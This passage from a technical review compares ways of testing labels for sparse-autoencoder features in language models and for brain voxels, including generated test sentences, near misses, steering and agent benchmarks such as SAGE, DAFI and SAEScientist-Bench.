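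Still, people also predicted activations better with SAEExplainer's labels, so the improvement isn't just an artefact of the score. Three people each read labels for 50 features and chose which of two texts would activate each feature. The other text was similar in meaning but had zero activation. The readers were right for 43.7 features on average with SAEExplainer's labels, 40.7 with Claude's and 31 with Neuronpedia's default labels, where guessing would give 25. This check had no writer model to exploit and used harder controls. A label that was far too narrow would also have failed, because the reader would not have recognised the activating text. However, the lead over Claude is only three features, and the activating texts all activated their features strongly, so the check barely tested whether the labels cover weaker activations.

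A generation score can therefore be useful for training, as long as the final test uses a different measure. Testing near misses would show whether each part of a label is necessary, and testing corpus passages from the whole activation range would show what the label leaves out.

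## Generated stories that test labels of brain responses

Some of the researchers behind SASC later tested labels in a brain scanner, using a method called generative causal testing (GCT). GPT-4 writes a story from the labels of several small areas of a person's brain. The person then reads the story in the scanner, and the researchers check whether each area responds most to the paragraph written for it. *A generative framework to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories* (Antonello, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes tests on three people. The method is called causal because the researchers change what someone reads and measure the effect, instead of looking for patterns in responses to existing stories.

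### From twenty hours of listening to a new scan

The scans used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity. The scanner divides the brain into cubes called voxels, here 2.6 millimetres wide, each containing a great many neurons. The method has six steps.

1. Each person listens to about 20 hours of spoken stories over 20 sessions, which gives roughly 33,000 readings per voxel.
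2. The researchers run the transcripts through a language model and fit a linear model that predicts each voxel's response from the language model's internal values. This is the encoding model.
3. SASC labels 500 well-predicted voxels per person. At this stage, the encoding model's predictions stand in for real responses.
4. The researchers choose 17 voxels per person with varied labels. They consider only voxels for which two encoding models, built from different language models, largely agree about which phrases produce a high response.
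5. GPT-4 writes a story with one paragraph for each voxel's label. Its prompt also includes phrases that the encoding model ranks highly for that voxel.
6. The person reads the new stories in the scanner at about the speed of speech.

If $\mathbf{h}(t)$ is the language model's internal vector for the words heard at time $t$, in seconds, the predicted response of voxel $v$ is

$$\hat{r}_v(t) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} \mathbf{w}_{v,k}\cdot\mathbf{h}(t-2k)$$

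The sum covers words heard two, four, six and eight seconds earlier because blood oxygen peaks about six seconds after the words that cause the response. Each label gets a whole paragraph because of this same delay.

A voxel's result is its average response to its own paragraph minus its average response to all the others, in standard deviations of that voxel's signal. Of the 51 voxels, 41 responded more to their own paragraph, and the average increase was 0.198 standard deviations. The increase was statistically significant in each of the three people. A voxel with an uninformative label would still respond more to its own paragraph about half the time, so perhaps ten of the 41 successes were luck, matching the ten failures.

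Related labels made the test somewhat harder. A voxel labelled "directions" often responded to the paragraphs about locations and measurements too, which raised the average that its own paragraph had to exceed.

The comparison is only with other generated paragraphs, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4's text activates a voxel more than the passages in ordinary stories that activate it most. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) uses a stricter standard for neurons in the visual areas of monkeys' brains. A language model turns each neuron's label into prompts for an image generator, and the images have to drive the neuron to the extreme percentiles of its responses to natural images, which many of them did.

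### How much of the possible effect the stories achieved

Because fMRI is noisy, even a perfect label could produce only a limited effect, so an increase of 0.198 standard deviations may be larger than it sounds. Antonello's team estimated this ceiling for one person, S02, who had read six stories instead of two. They took the effect that the encoding model predicted, capped extreme predictions at two, three or four standard deviations, and multiplied the result by the model's accuracy on the new stories, corrected for noise in the scans. The table shows a few of the 17 voxels, with the range of ceilings from the different caps.

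| Label | Predicted effect | Estimated ceiling | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements | 3.43 | 1.20 to 1.88 | 0.79 |
| Food preparation | 1.61 | 1.24 to 1.87 | 0.60 |
| Locations | 1.90 | 0.90 to 1.42 | 0.46 |
| Birthdays | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Surprise | 1.38 | 0.47 to 0.65 | −0.14 |
| Average of all 17 | 1.49 | 0.53 to 0.83 | 0.26 |

On average, the stories reached between a third and a half of the estimated ceiling. The estimate is rough. The "birthdays" voxel exceeded its ceiling, and the noise correction gave two voxels an accuracy above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. The ceiling also depends on the encoding model's accuracy, so a voxel with a poor encoding model gets a low ceiling, and even a mediocre label can approach it.

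### Which part of a label the story tests

GPT-4 saw phrases from the encoding model as well as the label, so a paragraph could activate a voxel through a phrase that the label doesn't cover. Other voxels that SASC had given the same label provide a check on this, since nobody chose the phrases for them. They responded by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.19 for the intended voxels, so most of the effect doesn't depend on phrases picked for a particular voxel.

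A label can also pass this test while being too narrow. Antonello and colleagues doubt that any part of the brain specialises in birthdays and think the voxel more plausibly responds to something like social gatherings. A birthday party is also a social gathering, so a paragraph about one can't distinguish between these explanations, but paragraphs about a picnic with friends and someone spending a birthday alone might.

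Labels seldom failed because the generated paragraphs matched them poorly. A language model checked what share of each paragraph's three-word phrases fit its label, and this share was almost uncorrelated with the measured effect (average correlation −0.05). The team concluded that most failures came from the encoding models, which can predict a voxel's responses to ordinary stories well for the wrong reasons. The best predictor of a label's success was how closely the two encoding models agreed on which phrases produce a high response.

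Some voxels may need more than one label. When the team predicted each voxel's response from the answer to a single yes-or-no question about the text, the predictions were only about half as accurate as the full encoding model's. But when they wrote stories from two different labels for the same voxel, usually only one label worked. They attribute this to SASC's reliance on the phrases with the highest predicted responses, which may leave out a voxel's second theme.

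### Location names without directions

Properties that usually occur together in natural text are hard to separate, as with the GPT-2 XL neuron whose label was "days of the week" although the word "on" also mattered. Location names and directions pose the same problem for the brain, because people often use them in the same sentence, as in "drive north from Austin". Suppose an area's response is

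$$r = a\,n + b\,d$$

where $n$ is 1 if a passage contains location names and $d$ is 1 if it contains directions, and each is 0 otherwise. If every passage has both or neither, the data reveal only $a + b$. An area that responds only to names ($a = 2$, $b = 0$) looks the same as one that responds only to directions ($a = 0$, $b = 2$). If the two properties usually but not always occur together, more data can separate them, but slowly. With a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the variance of the estimates of $a$ and $b$ grows by a factor of $1/(1-\rho^2)$. At $\rho = 0.9$, researchers would need about five times as much text as they would if the properties were unrelated. A writer model can produce names without directions, and directions without names, on request.

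Antonello and colleagues tried this on three areas that respond to places: the retrosplenial cortex (RSC), the occipital place area (OPA) and the parahippocampal place area (PPA). Stories written from each area's own label activated all three areas. The team then looked for labels that would produce a high response in one area and low responses in the other two. These are the labels for S02:

| Area | First label | Label chosen to separate it | Result in S02 |
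|---|---|---|---|
| RSC | Travel and location names | Location names | Separated |
| OPA | Direction and location descriptions | Spatial positioning and directions | Activated all three areas |
| PPA | Scenes and settings | Unappetizing foods | Separated |

For the OPA and PPA paragraphs, the team told GPT-4 to avoid specific location names such as "New York". They also say they kept directions out of the paragraphs about location names, but the prompts they list contain no such instruction. If some directions remained, the RSC result would be less conclusive.

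In another person, S03, the method separated all three areas, and four of the six labels were the same. Microsoft Research's *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments*, a 2026 summary written after *Nature Neuroscience* had accepted the paper, describes the three areas as successfully separated, which is only partly true of S02.

The search gave the label "unappetizing foods" to the PPA, an area known for responding to scenes, because it compared the PPA's response with the average of the other two areas. Suppose the PPA's response is 5 for scenes and 2 for unappetizing foods, while the other two areas average 5 and 0. The difference is 0 for scenes and 2 for foods, so the search selects foods even though the PPA responds much more to scenes. Someone who saw only the label "unappetizing foods" would badly misunderstand what the area responds to.

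Using the same approach, the team found no text that could activate one of five language areas while suppressing the others. They regard this as strong evidence that the areas do the same thing, but the areas could also differ in something a topic label doesn't express, such as how hard the text is to process. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, found such a difference. A sentence's cross-entropy, which they call surprisal, explained responses in the frontal language areas fairly well on its own, while responses in the temporal areas depended more on content.

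### Prompting, steering and guided decoding compared

Antonello and colleagues also tried to generate text to elicit brain responses without using labels. They used steering for the same brain areas as GCT and a form of guided decoding for a different target.

For steering, the team used the encoding model's weights for a brain area as the direction to add to the language model's internal vector. This only works if the encoding model takes its inputs from the same language model that writes the text, so the team built new encoding models from Llama 3 70B. They tried 40 steering strengths on eight brain areas and generated the first 100 tokens of a story each time. They scored the text with the predictions of their original encoding model, which was based on an older LLaMA model. Using a different model helps reveal text that scores well only because of one model's quirks. Rereading a steered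 passage without steering is a similar check for a language-model feature.

For S02, stronger steering raised the predicted response until the text began to break down, and at very high strengths the model often repeated one token. For S03, steering didn't raise the original model's predictions significantly. The team think it overfitted to peculiarities of Llama 3.

In full stories, the steering strength that worked best for single paragraphs did poorly when the model had to switch between brain areas, and neither steering less strongly nor sampling more randomly helped much. Asking GPT-5 to finish each paragraph with less repetitive sentences did help, but the stories still had considerably lower predicted responses than separately steered paragraphs, which in turn did considerably worse than GCT.

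The comparison favoured GCT because its labels came at least partly from the same encoding model that scored the results, while the steered text had to transfer from one encoding model to another. No one read the steered stories in a scanner, so the gap might be smaller in real brains.

Guided decoding had a stranger target, a checkerboard of high and low responses across a patch of the prefrontal cortex. The team used an existing algorithm for reconstructing what someone heard from a brain scan, but gave it the checkerboard as if it were a real scan. In outline, such a decoder looks for text $x$ that has a high value of

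$$p(x)\,\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\mathbf{r}-\hat{\mathbf{r}}(x))^\top \Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf{r}-\hat{\mathbf{r}}(x))\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{r}$ is the target pattern, $\hat{\mathbf{r}}(x)$ is the pattern the encoding model predicts for the text $x$, and $\Sigma$ describes the noise in the scans. The language model supplies $p(x)$, and the decoder uses beam search. The formula has the same form as the weighted distribution for activating a feature, except that the score is highest when the prediction matches the target and falls if the prediction overshoots.

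ChatGPT then tidied the result, but it was still hard to follow. One passage describes a letter "requesting an address to be posted but not mailed". The stories did not consistently produce the checkerboard when presented to a person in the scanner.

| Method | Basis of the text | Target | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting (GCT) | A label and example phrases | Single voxels and areas | New brain scans | 41 of 51 voxels responded more |
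| Steering | The encoding model's weights | The same areas as GCT | Predicted responses only | Mixed for single paragraphs, poor for stories |
| Guided decoding | The match between predicted and target patterns | A checkerboard | New brain scans | Unreliable |

The evidence that prompting works better than steering is therefore moderate. The guided-decoding result is weak evidence about which method is better, because no one tried to produce a checkerboard by prompting and, as the team points out, a brain may be unable to produce one at all.

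Both alternatives are still likely to struggle, because they search for text with a high predicted response and so tend to find text where the encoding model is wrong. The predictions were already far too high for the GCT stories, averaging 1.49 standard deviations when the measured effect was 0.26. A method that seeks even higher predictions will probably increase the error, especially if it produces text unlike the podcasts used to train the encoding model. A label restricts the text to topics GPT-4 can write about naturally, which leaves less room to exploit such errors.

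Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, also found that direct optimisation did worse than ordinary text. They used an encoding model based on GPT-2 XL to search about 1.8 million corpus sentences for those predicted to produce the highest and lowest responses in the language areas as a whole. In three new people, the 250 sentences with the highest predictions raised the response by 85.7% compared with a varied set of sentences, and the 250 with the lowest reduced it by 97.5%. They then used gradients to modify random sentences and tested the results on two people. The sentences meant to raise the response did so by 57%, but those meant to lower it failed, probably because many of them read like lists of words.

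The corpus sentences with high predictions were also unusual. One was "Turin loves me not, nor will." Tuckute and colleagues found that the response of these areas depends largely on how surprising and how well formed a sentence is. So if a paragraph written from a label activates a language area, odd wording could be the cause. GCT partly controls for this by comparing paragraphs from the same writer model, but a paragraph about measurements may still be less predictable than one about laughter. Matching the paragraphs on cross-entropy would be a stronger control.

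### What changes when the activation is exact

An SAE feature always gives the same activation for the same text on the same model. In S02's 17 voxels, the average reliability of responses to a single hearing of an ordinary story was 0.15, where 1 would mean no noise. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about 23 repeats of the same story, by the standard formula for averaging repeated measurements. The subject model can also process thousands of passages in the time it takes to scan a person once, and it gives an activation for each token instead of a slow response spread over several seconds.

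Testing features also requires no encoding model, which removes what Antonello and colleagues consider the main cause of GCT's failures. For the same reason, GCT's advantage over steering may not apply to features. If a steered passage still activates a feature when the unaltered subject model reads it, the activation is real, however odd the passage is. In ContextBench, searches that measured activations directly did far better than GPT-4o working from a label and examples. But ContextBench scored only the strongest token, which suits a search that needs to find just one good trigger, whereas GCT averaged over a paragraph, which suits a writer model that stays on topic throughout.

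The design of the place experiment also works well for language-model features, and it is much stronger there because activations can be measured exactly. For two properties that tend to occur together, a researcher can ask for text with both, with each alone and with neither. Fifty sentences of each kind would take little compute and would also show whether a feature needs the combination, which separate effects $a$ and $b$ can't represent. The researcher can also change one word at a time and see which token's activation changes, whereas the brain experiment could compare only whole paragraphs.

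Searching for differences could also help with features, because large dictionaries contain many similar ones. A researcher could look for text that activates a feature for weddings but not one for wedding invitations. As with the PPA, the resulting label would describe how the two features differ and could describe either one poorly.

Lepori and colleagues connect the two kinds of label by predicting brain responses from SAE features in Gemma 2 2B. Features from one type of SAE predicted eight people's responses to 200 sentences about as well as the model's full internal vectors did, using an average of 18 features per voxel. The researchers interpreted the voxels by labelling these features by hand from top corpus examples on Neuronpedia, so an error in a feature's label would carry over to the interpretation of the voxel.

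Two of the selected features show how easily this could happen. They activate on the first token of any passage, and because the researchers averaged activations over each sentence, the result depended mainly on the sentence's length. An activation of 12 on the first token gives an average of 2 for a six-token sentence but 1 for a twelve-token sentence. Lepori's team noticed this and labelled both features "token count". A test using stories about different topics could easily have failed to reveal the effect, but asking a writer model for short and long sentences on the same topic would reveal it without a brain scan.

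## SAGE, an agent that writes test sentences and revises the label

SASC and similar methods write text from a label to score it, but they don't use the results to improve the label. In *SAGE*, a language model also looks at the sentences that failed, revises the label and tests it again, as a researcher would. In the main comparison, on 120 features, sentences written from SAGE's labels strongly activated the feature about twice as often as sentences written from labels produced in a single step. The improvement in predicting activations on existing text was much smaller.

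### GPT-4 revises its own labels

The idea goes back to Bills and colleagues, whose labels scored higher after GPT-4 revised them using its own counterexamples. OpenAI's summary gives no figure for the gain. The original labels had plenty of room for improvement, since the vast majority scored poorly and people wrote better ones than GPT-4 did.

OpenAI's paper credits Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and with first noticing that the labels were too broad. A counterexample such as "bus stop" reveals this problem, but OpenAI's score could easily fail to reflect the correction, because few of its excerpts would contain the wrong kind of "stop". The gain in score may therefore understate how much the revisions helped.

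### How SAGE tests rival labels

SAGE starts from corpus examples and then relies on text of its own.

1. The program takes ten of the feature's strongest corpus examples from Neuronpedia.
2. A language model proposes four labels. Its instructions ask for specific claims that a test could contradict, including at least one about what should not activate the feature.
3. For each label, the model writes a text that should activate the feature strongly if the label is right.
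4. The program runs the text through the subject model and records the feature's activation.
5. The model accepts the label, rejects it after repeated failures, refines its wording after a partial success, or keeps it and writes a different test. (The paper calls this last choice "refute", although the label survives.)
6. The program repeats steps 3 to 5 until the model has accepted or rejected every label, or until it reaches a limit on rounds. The model sees earlier results when it writes new tests.
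7. In a final review, the model looks for gaps in the evidence, requests more tests if necessary, and combines the accepted labels into one description.

GPT-5 filled every role, and only the activations came from outside it. If it missed a possibility when proposing the labels, it could easily miss it again when writing the tests and interpreting the results.

Retesting also gives a bad label more chances to pass. Suppose a feature responds only to "can't", its label is "n't contractions", and one in five of the sentences GPT-5 writes from that label contains "can't". If one strong activation were enough, the label would pass within five tries with probability $1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$. SAGE reduces this risk by asking for at least two or three tests per label and by including sentences that should not activate the feature.

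SAGE can accept several labels for one feature, so it can describe a feature that responds to unrelated things. For one feature in the model Qwen3-4B, it accepted one label for the lowercase word "amnesty" and another for the words "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong". The second label excludes "Amsterdam" and "hamster". It reads like a list of test results, and a writer model could score well on it by reusing the three words. A better test would use a new word, such as "Halmstad", a Swedish city whose name contains the same "msta" as "Darmstadt". If the feature responds to that sequence of letters, it should activate on "Halmstad" too, unless the model splits the name into tokens differently.

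### "Can't", and the lock on a door

Neuronpedia labelled another Qwen3-4B feature as English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", and neither activated the feature at all. SAGE's final label describes the "'t" that follows "can". All three words end in "'t", so the word before it must matter. The original label was an understandable generalisation, since "can't" is a negative contraction, but passages containing "can't" don't show that the feature responds to other contractions.

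The second case is a feature in layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B. Its Neuronpedia label was about multithreading synchronisation (methods that stop parallel parts of a program from interfering with each other), especially locks. SAGE found that the feature activated on locking code in Python, C++ and Java. It did not activate on "He turned the lock on the door", or on "unlock" and "Sherlock" in ordinary language.

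The door sentence does less to improve the label than "won't" did. Neuronpedia's label was already about programming, so nobody relying on it would have expected a sentence about a door to activate the feature. The sentence also differs from the code in both topic and format. "Both threads were waiting for the lock" would keep the topic and change the format, so testing it would show whether the feature responds to prose about thread locks or only to code.

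Many of SAGE's final labels describe particular strings of text. For example, a label about land habitats became one about the word "terrestrial", and a label about Java exceptions became one about "IllegalArgument". The new labels may well be more accurate, but the final review specifies test sentences of only 3 to 10 words, and a feature that needs a paragraph of context might not activate on any of them.

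### Better at producing activating text than at predicting activations

The comparison used ten random features from each of four layers in three models. The baseline was Neuronpedia's labelling method, which also used GPT-5. Generative accuracy is the share of written sentences that activate the feature to more than half of its highest activation in the corpus, a measure SAEExplainer later adopted. Predictive accuracy is a correlation score like OpenAI's, measured on other passages with high, medium and low activations. Each cell gives the baseline's result first and SAGE's second.

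| Model | Layer | Generative accuracy | Predictive accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 | 0.26 → 0.59 | 0.62 → 0.80 |
| | 7 | 0.57 → 0.77 | 0.60 → 0.71 |
| | 11 | 0.30 → 0.52 | 0.67 → 0.71 |
| | 23 | 0.12 → 0.67 | 0.52 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | 0.22 → 0.54 | 0.68 → 0.72 |
| | 7 | 0.25 → 0.54 | 0.64 → 0.66 |
| | 11 | 0.12 → 0.23 | 0.65 → 0.65 |
| | 23 | 0.09 → 0.28 | 0.65 → 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3 | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.68 → 0.83 |
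| | 7 | 0.30 → 0.80 | 0.65 → 0.70 |
| | 11 | 0.36 → 0.56 | 0.70 → 0.74 |
| | 23 | 0.28 → 0.56 | 0.64 → 0.67 |

On average, generative accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.59 and predictive accuracy from 0.64 to 0.71. Each layer's average covers ten features, so one feature going from complete failure to complete success raises it by 0.10. That could account for nearly all of the gain in layer 11 of Qwen3-4B, from 0.12 to 0.23. But generative accuracy rose in all twelve layers, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

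The "can't" feature suggests why the predictive gains are smaller. Passages that activate it contain "can't", and both labels correctly predict an activation there. The broad label does worse only if the same passage also contains a word like "don't". But when a model writes new sentences from the broad label, it will often use "don't" and "won't", which makes it obvious that the label is too broad.

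Generative accuracy also favours SAGE because it is very similar to the test SAGE uses to accept labels. In general, generation scores are weaker evidence for a method's labels when the method has used such scores to choose them.

The paper's only ablation varied $k$, which made little difference to predictive accuracy: 0.648 at $k=5$, 0.664 at $k=10$ and 0.667 at $k=15$. Going from 10 to 15 took about 19% more tokens per round. The paper describes $k$ here as the number of starting labels, but elsewhere SAGE uses four labels and $k$ is the number of corpus examples. A more useful experiment would have kept the four labels and removed the activation feedback, to show how much of the improvement comes from testing and how much from letting GPT-5 write longer and more varied descriptions.

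*NeuronScope* (2026) also revises labels using activations, but for neurons. On three open models, its labels had higher correlation scores than those from methods that write a label once.

### DAFI counts near misses

The agent that Liu and colleagues used to try every token in the vocabulary is called DAFI (Dual-End Agentic Feature Interpretation). Besides searching for triggers, it scores and revises labels, and half of its score for an input label comes from near misses. From each label, a language model writes a set $P$ of prompts that should activate the feature and a set $B$ of closely related prompts that shouldn't. With an activation threshold $\tau$, the two success rates are

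$$\text{Act} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}\mathbf{1}[f(x)>\tau] \qquad\qquad \text{Bnd} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\mathbf{1}[f(x)\le\tau]$$

and the Input score is their harmonic mean, $2\,\text{Act}\,\text{Bnd}/(\text{Act}+\text{Bnd})$, which is low if either rate is low. Liu and colleagues compared DAFI with SAGE on 100 features from Gemma 2 2B.

| Method | Prompts that activated as expected | Near misses that stayed silent | Input score | Tokens per feature |
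|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 84.6% | 72.8% | 78.3% | 0.80 million |
| DAFI | 91.6% | 91.2% | 91.4% | 0.76 million |

Most of DAFI's advantage over SAGE comes from near misses, so a test that used only matching sentences would not have shown it. More than a quarter of the near misses written from SAGE's labels activated the feature anyway, which means the boundary described in those labels was wrong.

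The advantage is probably somewhat inflated, because DAFI tries up to ten rounds, keeps the one with the best scores and reports those same scores. Each rate seems to come from about five prompts, since Liu and colleagues found the same pass rate with thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8 but a much lower one with 0.9. A label whose true rates are both 70% would have about a 28% chance of getting at least four out of five on both. If the agent wrote new prompts each round without improving the label, the chance of passing at least once would be 63% in three rounds, which is about DAFI's average, and 96% in ten. As with SASC, testing the final label on new prompts would fix this.

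DAFI also tests what a feature does to the output. It amplifies the feature at the token where the feature activates most, then records the 30 next tokens whose scores rise most and the 30 whose scores fall most. The Output score is the share of the total rise that the output label covers, minus a penalty for covering tokens that fell. For example, suppose the scores of "cute", "lovely" and "the" rise by 4, 3 and 3, and the score of "fierce" falls by 2. The label "affectionate words" covers "cute" and "lovely", so it gets $7/10 = 0.7$. The broader label "emotional adjectives" also covers "fierce", so it gets $0.7 - 0.2 = 0.5$. DAFI's labels averaged 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for labels from Gur-Arieh and colleagues' amplification method, which does not revise its labels.

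It is useful to test what activates a feature separately from what the feature promotes, because a label that mixes the two can lead to the wrong test sentences. One feature activates on tourism but promotes the names of destinations, such as Malibu and Kauai. Another activates on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry", with no evident connection. Among the features whose two meanings differed, about nine in ten had a recognisable link between those meanings, as the tourism feature does.

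DAFI can change the context when no single token activates a feature. One layer 18 feature didn't activate on any of the roughly 256,000 tokens DAFI placed directly after the opening marker. With "Despite" before each token, 39 tokens activated it, including "soundness", "flawless" and "reassurance". The feature may respond to something good that the writer is about to set aside. For another feature, Neuronpedia's examples mostly showed the English word "the", while DAFI's token search found words for "in the" in several languages, such as the Italian "nella".

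DAFI stores successful revisions and reuses them on later features. After it had worked on 120 features, the share of 50 other features that passed all its tests had risen from 58% to 92%, and most of the gain came from the first 20. A general coding agent, Claude Code, reached an Input score of 94.0% on 25 features. Liu and colleagues gave it a ready-made nine-step pipeline, the same pass marks and a limit of ten rounds, but left it to work out how to fix each failure. Claude Code used about 13.3 million tokens per feature, so DAFI's way of choosing revisions seems to affect token use more than the quality of the input labels.

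### Agents that misread their own tests

An agent can write a good test and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) reversed the labelling task by giving each agent a concept, such as cats or Portuguese, and asking it to find the best feature for that concept among the 131,072 in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. The agent could submit up to 64 texts at a time and see either which features activated most or how strongly particular features activated.

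Ten agents each attempted 20 tasks three times. The rank score compares the chosen feature's position among all active features with that of a reference feature chosen by experts, which scores 100. Separation measures how well the activations distinguish texts that express the concept from near misses and unrelated texts. Steering measures how much the feature makes the model write about the concept. The overall score is the average of the three. These are the results for five of the agents:

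| Agent | Overall | Rank | Separation | Steering | Texts written per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | 85.6 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | |
| Kimi K3 | 65.8 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.4 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 78 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.3 | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 | 115 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.3 | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 88 |

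The agents were close to the experts on separation but far behind on steering. The experts had an unfair advantage because the researchers had used the evaluation texts, which the agents never saw, to check the reference features. Writing more texts didn't reliably help. Kimi K3 came first after writing about a third as many texts as Sol, which came seventh.

In the cat task, Claude Opus 5 designed its tests well. A sentence about a cat sleeping on a windowsill activated one candidate feature at 32.9 and the expert feature at 31.0, so it couldn't distinguish them. Opus then tried "Copycat killer", which activated the candidate at 44.0 and the expert feature at 1.3, and "Catalytic converter", which activated them at 24.5 and 0. The candidate was evidently responding to the letters "cat", and Opus rejected it.

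In a Portuguese task, the same agent wrote one passage in Portuguese, Spanish and English, which kept the topic constant. The feature it chose had an activation of 3.8 on the Portuguese version and 4.5 on the English one, so its own test showed that the feature was wrong. GLM-5.2 made a similar mistake when looking for a feature for clinical symptoms. The feature it chose had an activation of 70.3 on a patient history with no symptoms, but the agent dismissed this as negligible. The feature was probably responding to the style of medical records.

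### Designing a counterfactual

A counterfactual is easiest to interpret when it changes one thing. *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (2020), on explaining predictions to people, counts one or two differences as good and more than two as bad, partly because people learn unfamiliar categories more easily from single changes. For a feature, the main reason to change only one thing is that if two things change and the activation disappears, either could be responsible. The replacement should also make sense, because nonsense changes how ordinary the sentence is as well as its meaning.

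A researcher should also work out in advance what each plausible label predicts, and choose sentences on which the labels disagree. Here are three possible labels for the "can't" feature:

| Sentence | "n't" contractions | The word "can't" | Inability |
|---|---|---|---|
| She can't open the window. | Active | Active | Active |
| She won't open the window. | Active | Silent | Silent |
| She cannot open the window. | Silent | Silent | Active |

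SAGE's results for "won't" and "don't" rule out the first label but fit the other two equally well. "Cannot" would distinguish between them.

The prediction needs a number as well as a direction. Before running the Portuguese test, Opus could have decided to reject any feature that activated more than half as strongly on the English version as on the Portuguese one. The result of 4.5 against 3.8 would then have been a clear rejection. GLM could have set a similar limit for medical text without symptoms.

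Near misses can also come from existing text. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) pick sentences similar to activating ones and find that these expose faulty labels more effectively. Such sentences are natural, but they will usually differ from the activating ones in several ways, so they are better for showing that a label is too broad than for showing which part of it is wrong.

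Adding a suspected trigger to a text is as useful a test as removing one. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) inserted tokens into text and had a language model write counterexamples to test features that seemed to detect reasoning. For instance, if adding "therefore" to a recipe activates such a feature, the feature probably responds to the word rather than to reasoning. The conference version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, concludes that SAEs can favour simple patterns that merely occur alongside reasoning.

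An edit meant to test something else can change a text's length by accident. To find out whether a feature required connected Portuguese, Sol extended "Obrigado" ("thank you") into a long sentence, and the activation rose from 1.0 to 8.5. But the long sentence also had more words and different ones, and the benchmark averages the three strongest tokens, which tends to give longer texts higher scores. If a feature has an activation of 6 on every fifth token and 0 on the rest, a text of five tokens scores 2 and a text of fifteen scores 6, although the activation pattern is the same in both. Scrambling the long sentence would keep its words and length while removing the grammar.

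DAFI's "Despite" test has a similar problem, because adding the word also moved every candidate token one place further from the opening marker. Isolating the effect of "Despite", as Liu and colleagues say the comparison does, would require a second scan with a neutral word such as "The" in its place. In the window sentences, "can't" and "won't" should each take two tokens, so later tokens keep the same positions. "Cannot" may take only one, which is harmless if the researcher checks a version with an extra word earlier in the sentence.

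Researchers should compare the two versions of a sentence at the changed word and after it, because the maximum activation over the whole passage can hide the effect of the change. In "I can't see why she won't open the window", "can't" would keep the maximum high regardless of the feature's activation on "won't".

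## Feature sensitivity, or whether a feature responds to new text like its own examples

A sentence written from a label may fail to activate a feature because the label is too broad, as "belt" was for the feature that activates on "under someone's belt". It may also fail because the feature responds to only some of the text it appears to be about, in which case even a perfect label would lead to failures. Tests that start from a label, such as SASC, can't distinguish between these two causes.

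In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measure a feature's sensitivity without using its label. A language model generates new passages similar to ones that activate the feature, and sensitivity is the share of the new passages that also activate it.

### Imitating a feature's own examples

The method has four steps.

1. A program runs 2 million tokens of ordinary text through the subject model, in sequences of 128 tokens.
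2. For each feature, it picks 15 places where the feature activates: the ten strongest, and five drawn at random with a preference for stronger activations. It cuts out a snippet around each, with ten tokens on either side.
3. GPT-4.1-mini reads the 15 snippets, with the activating tokens marked, and writes ten new ones in a single reply. Its instructions are to keep whatever all the examples share and to vary only what varies among them.
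4. The program runs the new snippets $x_1,\dots,x_{10}$ through the subject model and calculates

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\mathbf{1}[f(x_j) > 0]$$

In early trials, when Tian and colleagues also gave the writer model an automatic label, fewer of its texts activated the feature. They think the labels were sometimes too general. GPT-4o had a similar problem in ContextBench, where it followed a misleading label even though it was also given the corpus examples.

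Without a label, a bad description can no longer cause a low score. But the writer model still has to infer what the 15 snippets have in common, and if it infers the wrong pattern, all ten texts may fail to activate the feature.

Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson of Anthropic did use labels in an earlier measurement, published on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread in 2024. They searched existing text instead of generating it, so that a model only had to recognise a concept, not reproduce all its uses in the right proportions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 160,000 snippets for relevance to four concepts that Templeton and colleagues had used to describe features. The features for brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions did not activate on most of the relevant snippets. For example, the brain-science feature did not activate on a passage about nerve fibres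 in the central nervous system, and the tourist-attractions feature did not activate on a description of Angkor Wat.

Those features might still respond reliably to text like their own examples. "Brain science" is a loose description, and the feature may respond to something much narrower. Searching real text also requires a large dataset. The 160,000 snippets contained about 20 million tokens, but too few snippets concerned the Golden Gate Bridge to test that feature.

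### Interpretable features that often stay silent

Tian and colleagues applied their method to Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2 models. They sampled 10,000 features from a dictionary of about a million for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and 2,061 of them met the conditions for testing. Most of these had high sensitivity, but scores ranged from 0 to 1.

An automatic test rated 1,347 of the features as highly interpretable, meaning that a language model could predict their activations well from their labels. Of these, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (2%) had 0.2 or less. Chance explains few of these low scores. If the ten texts are independent, a feature with a true sensitivity of 0.9 has about one chance in 600 of scoring 0.5 or less, so if all 1,347 features had that sensitivity, only about two would score that low.

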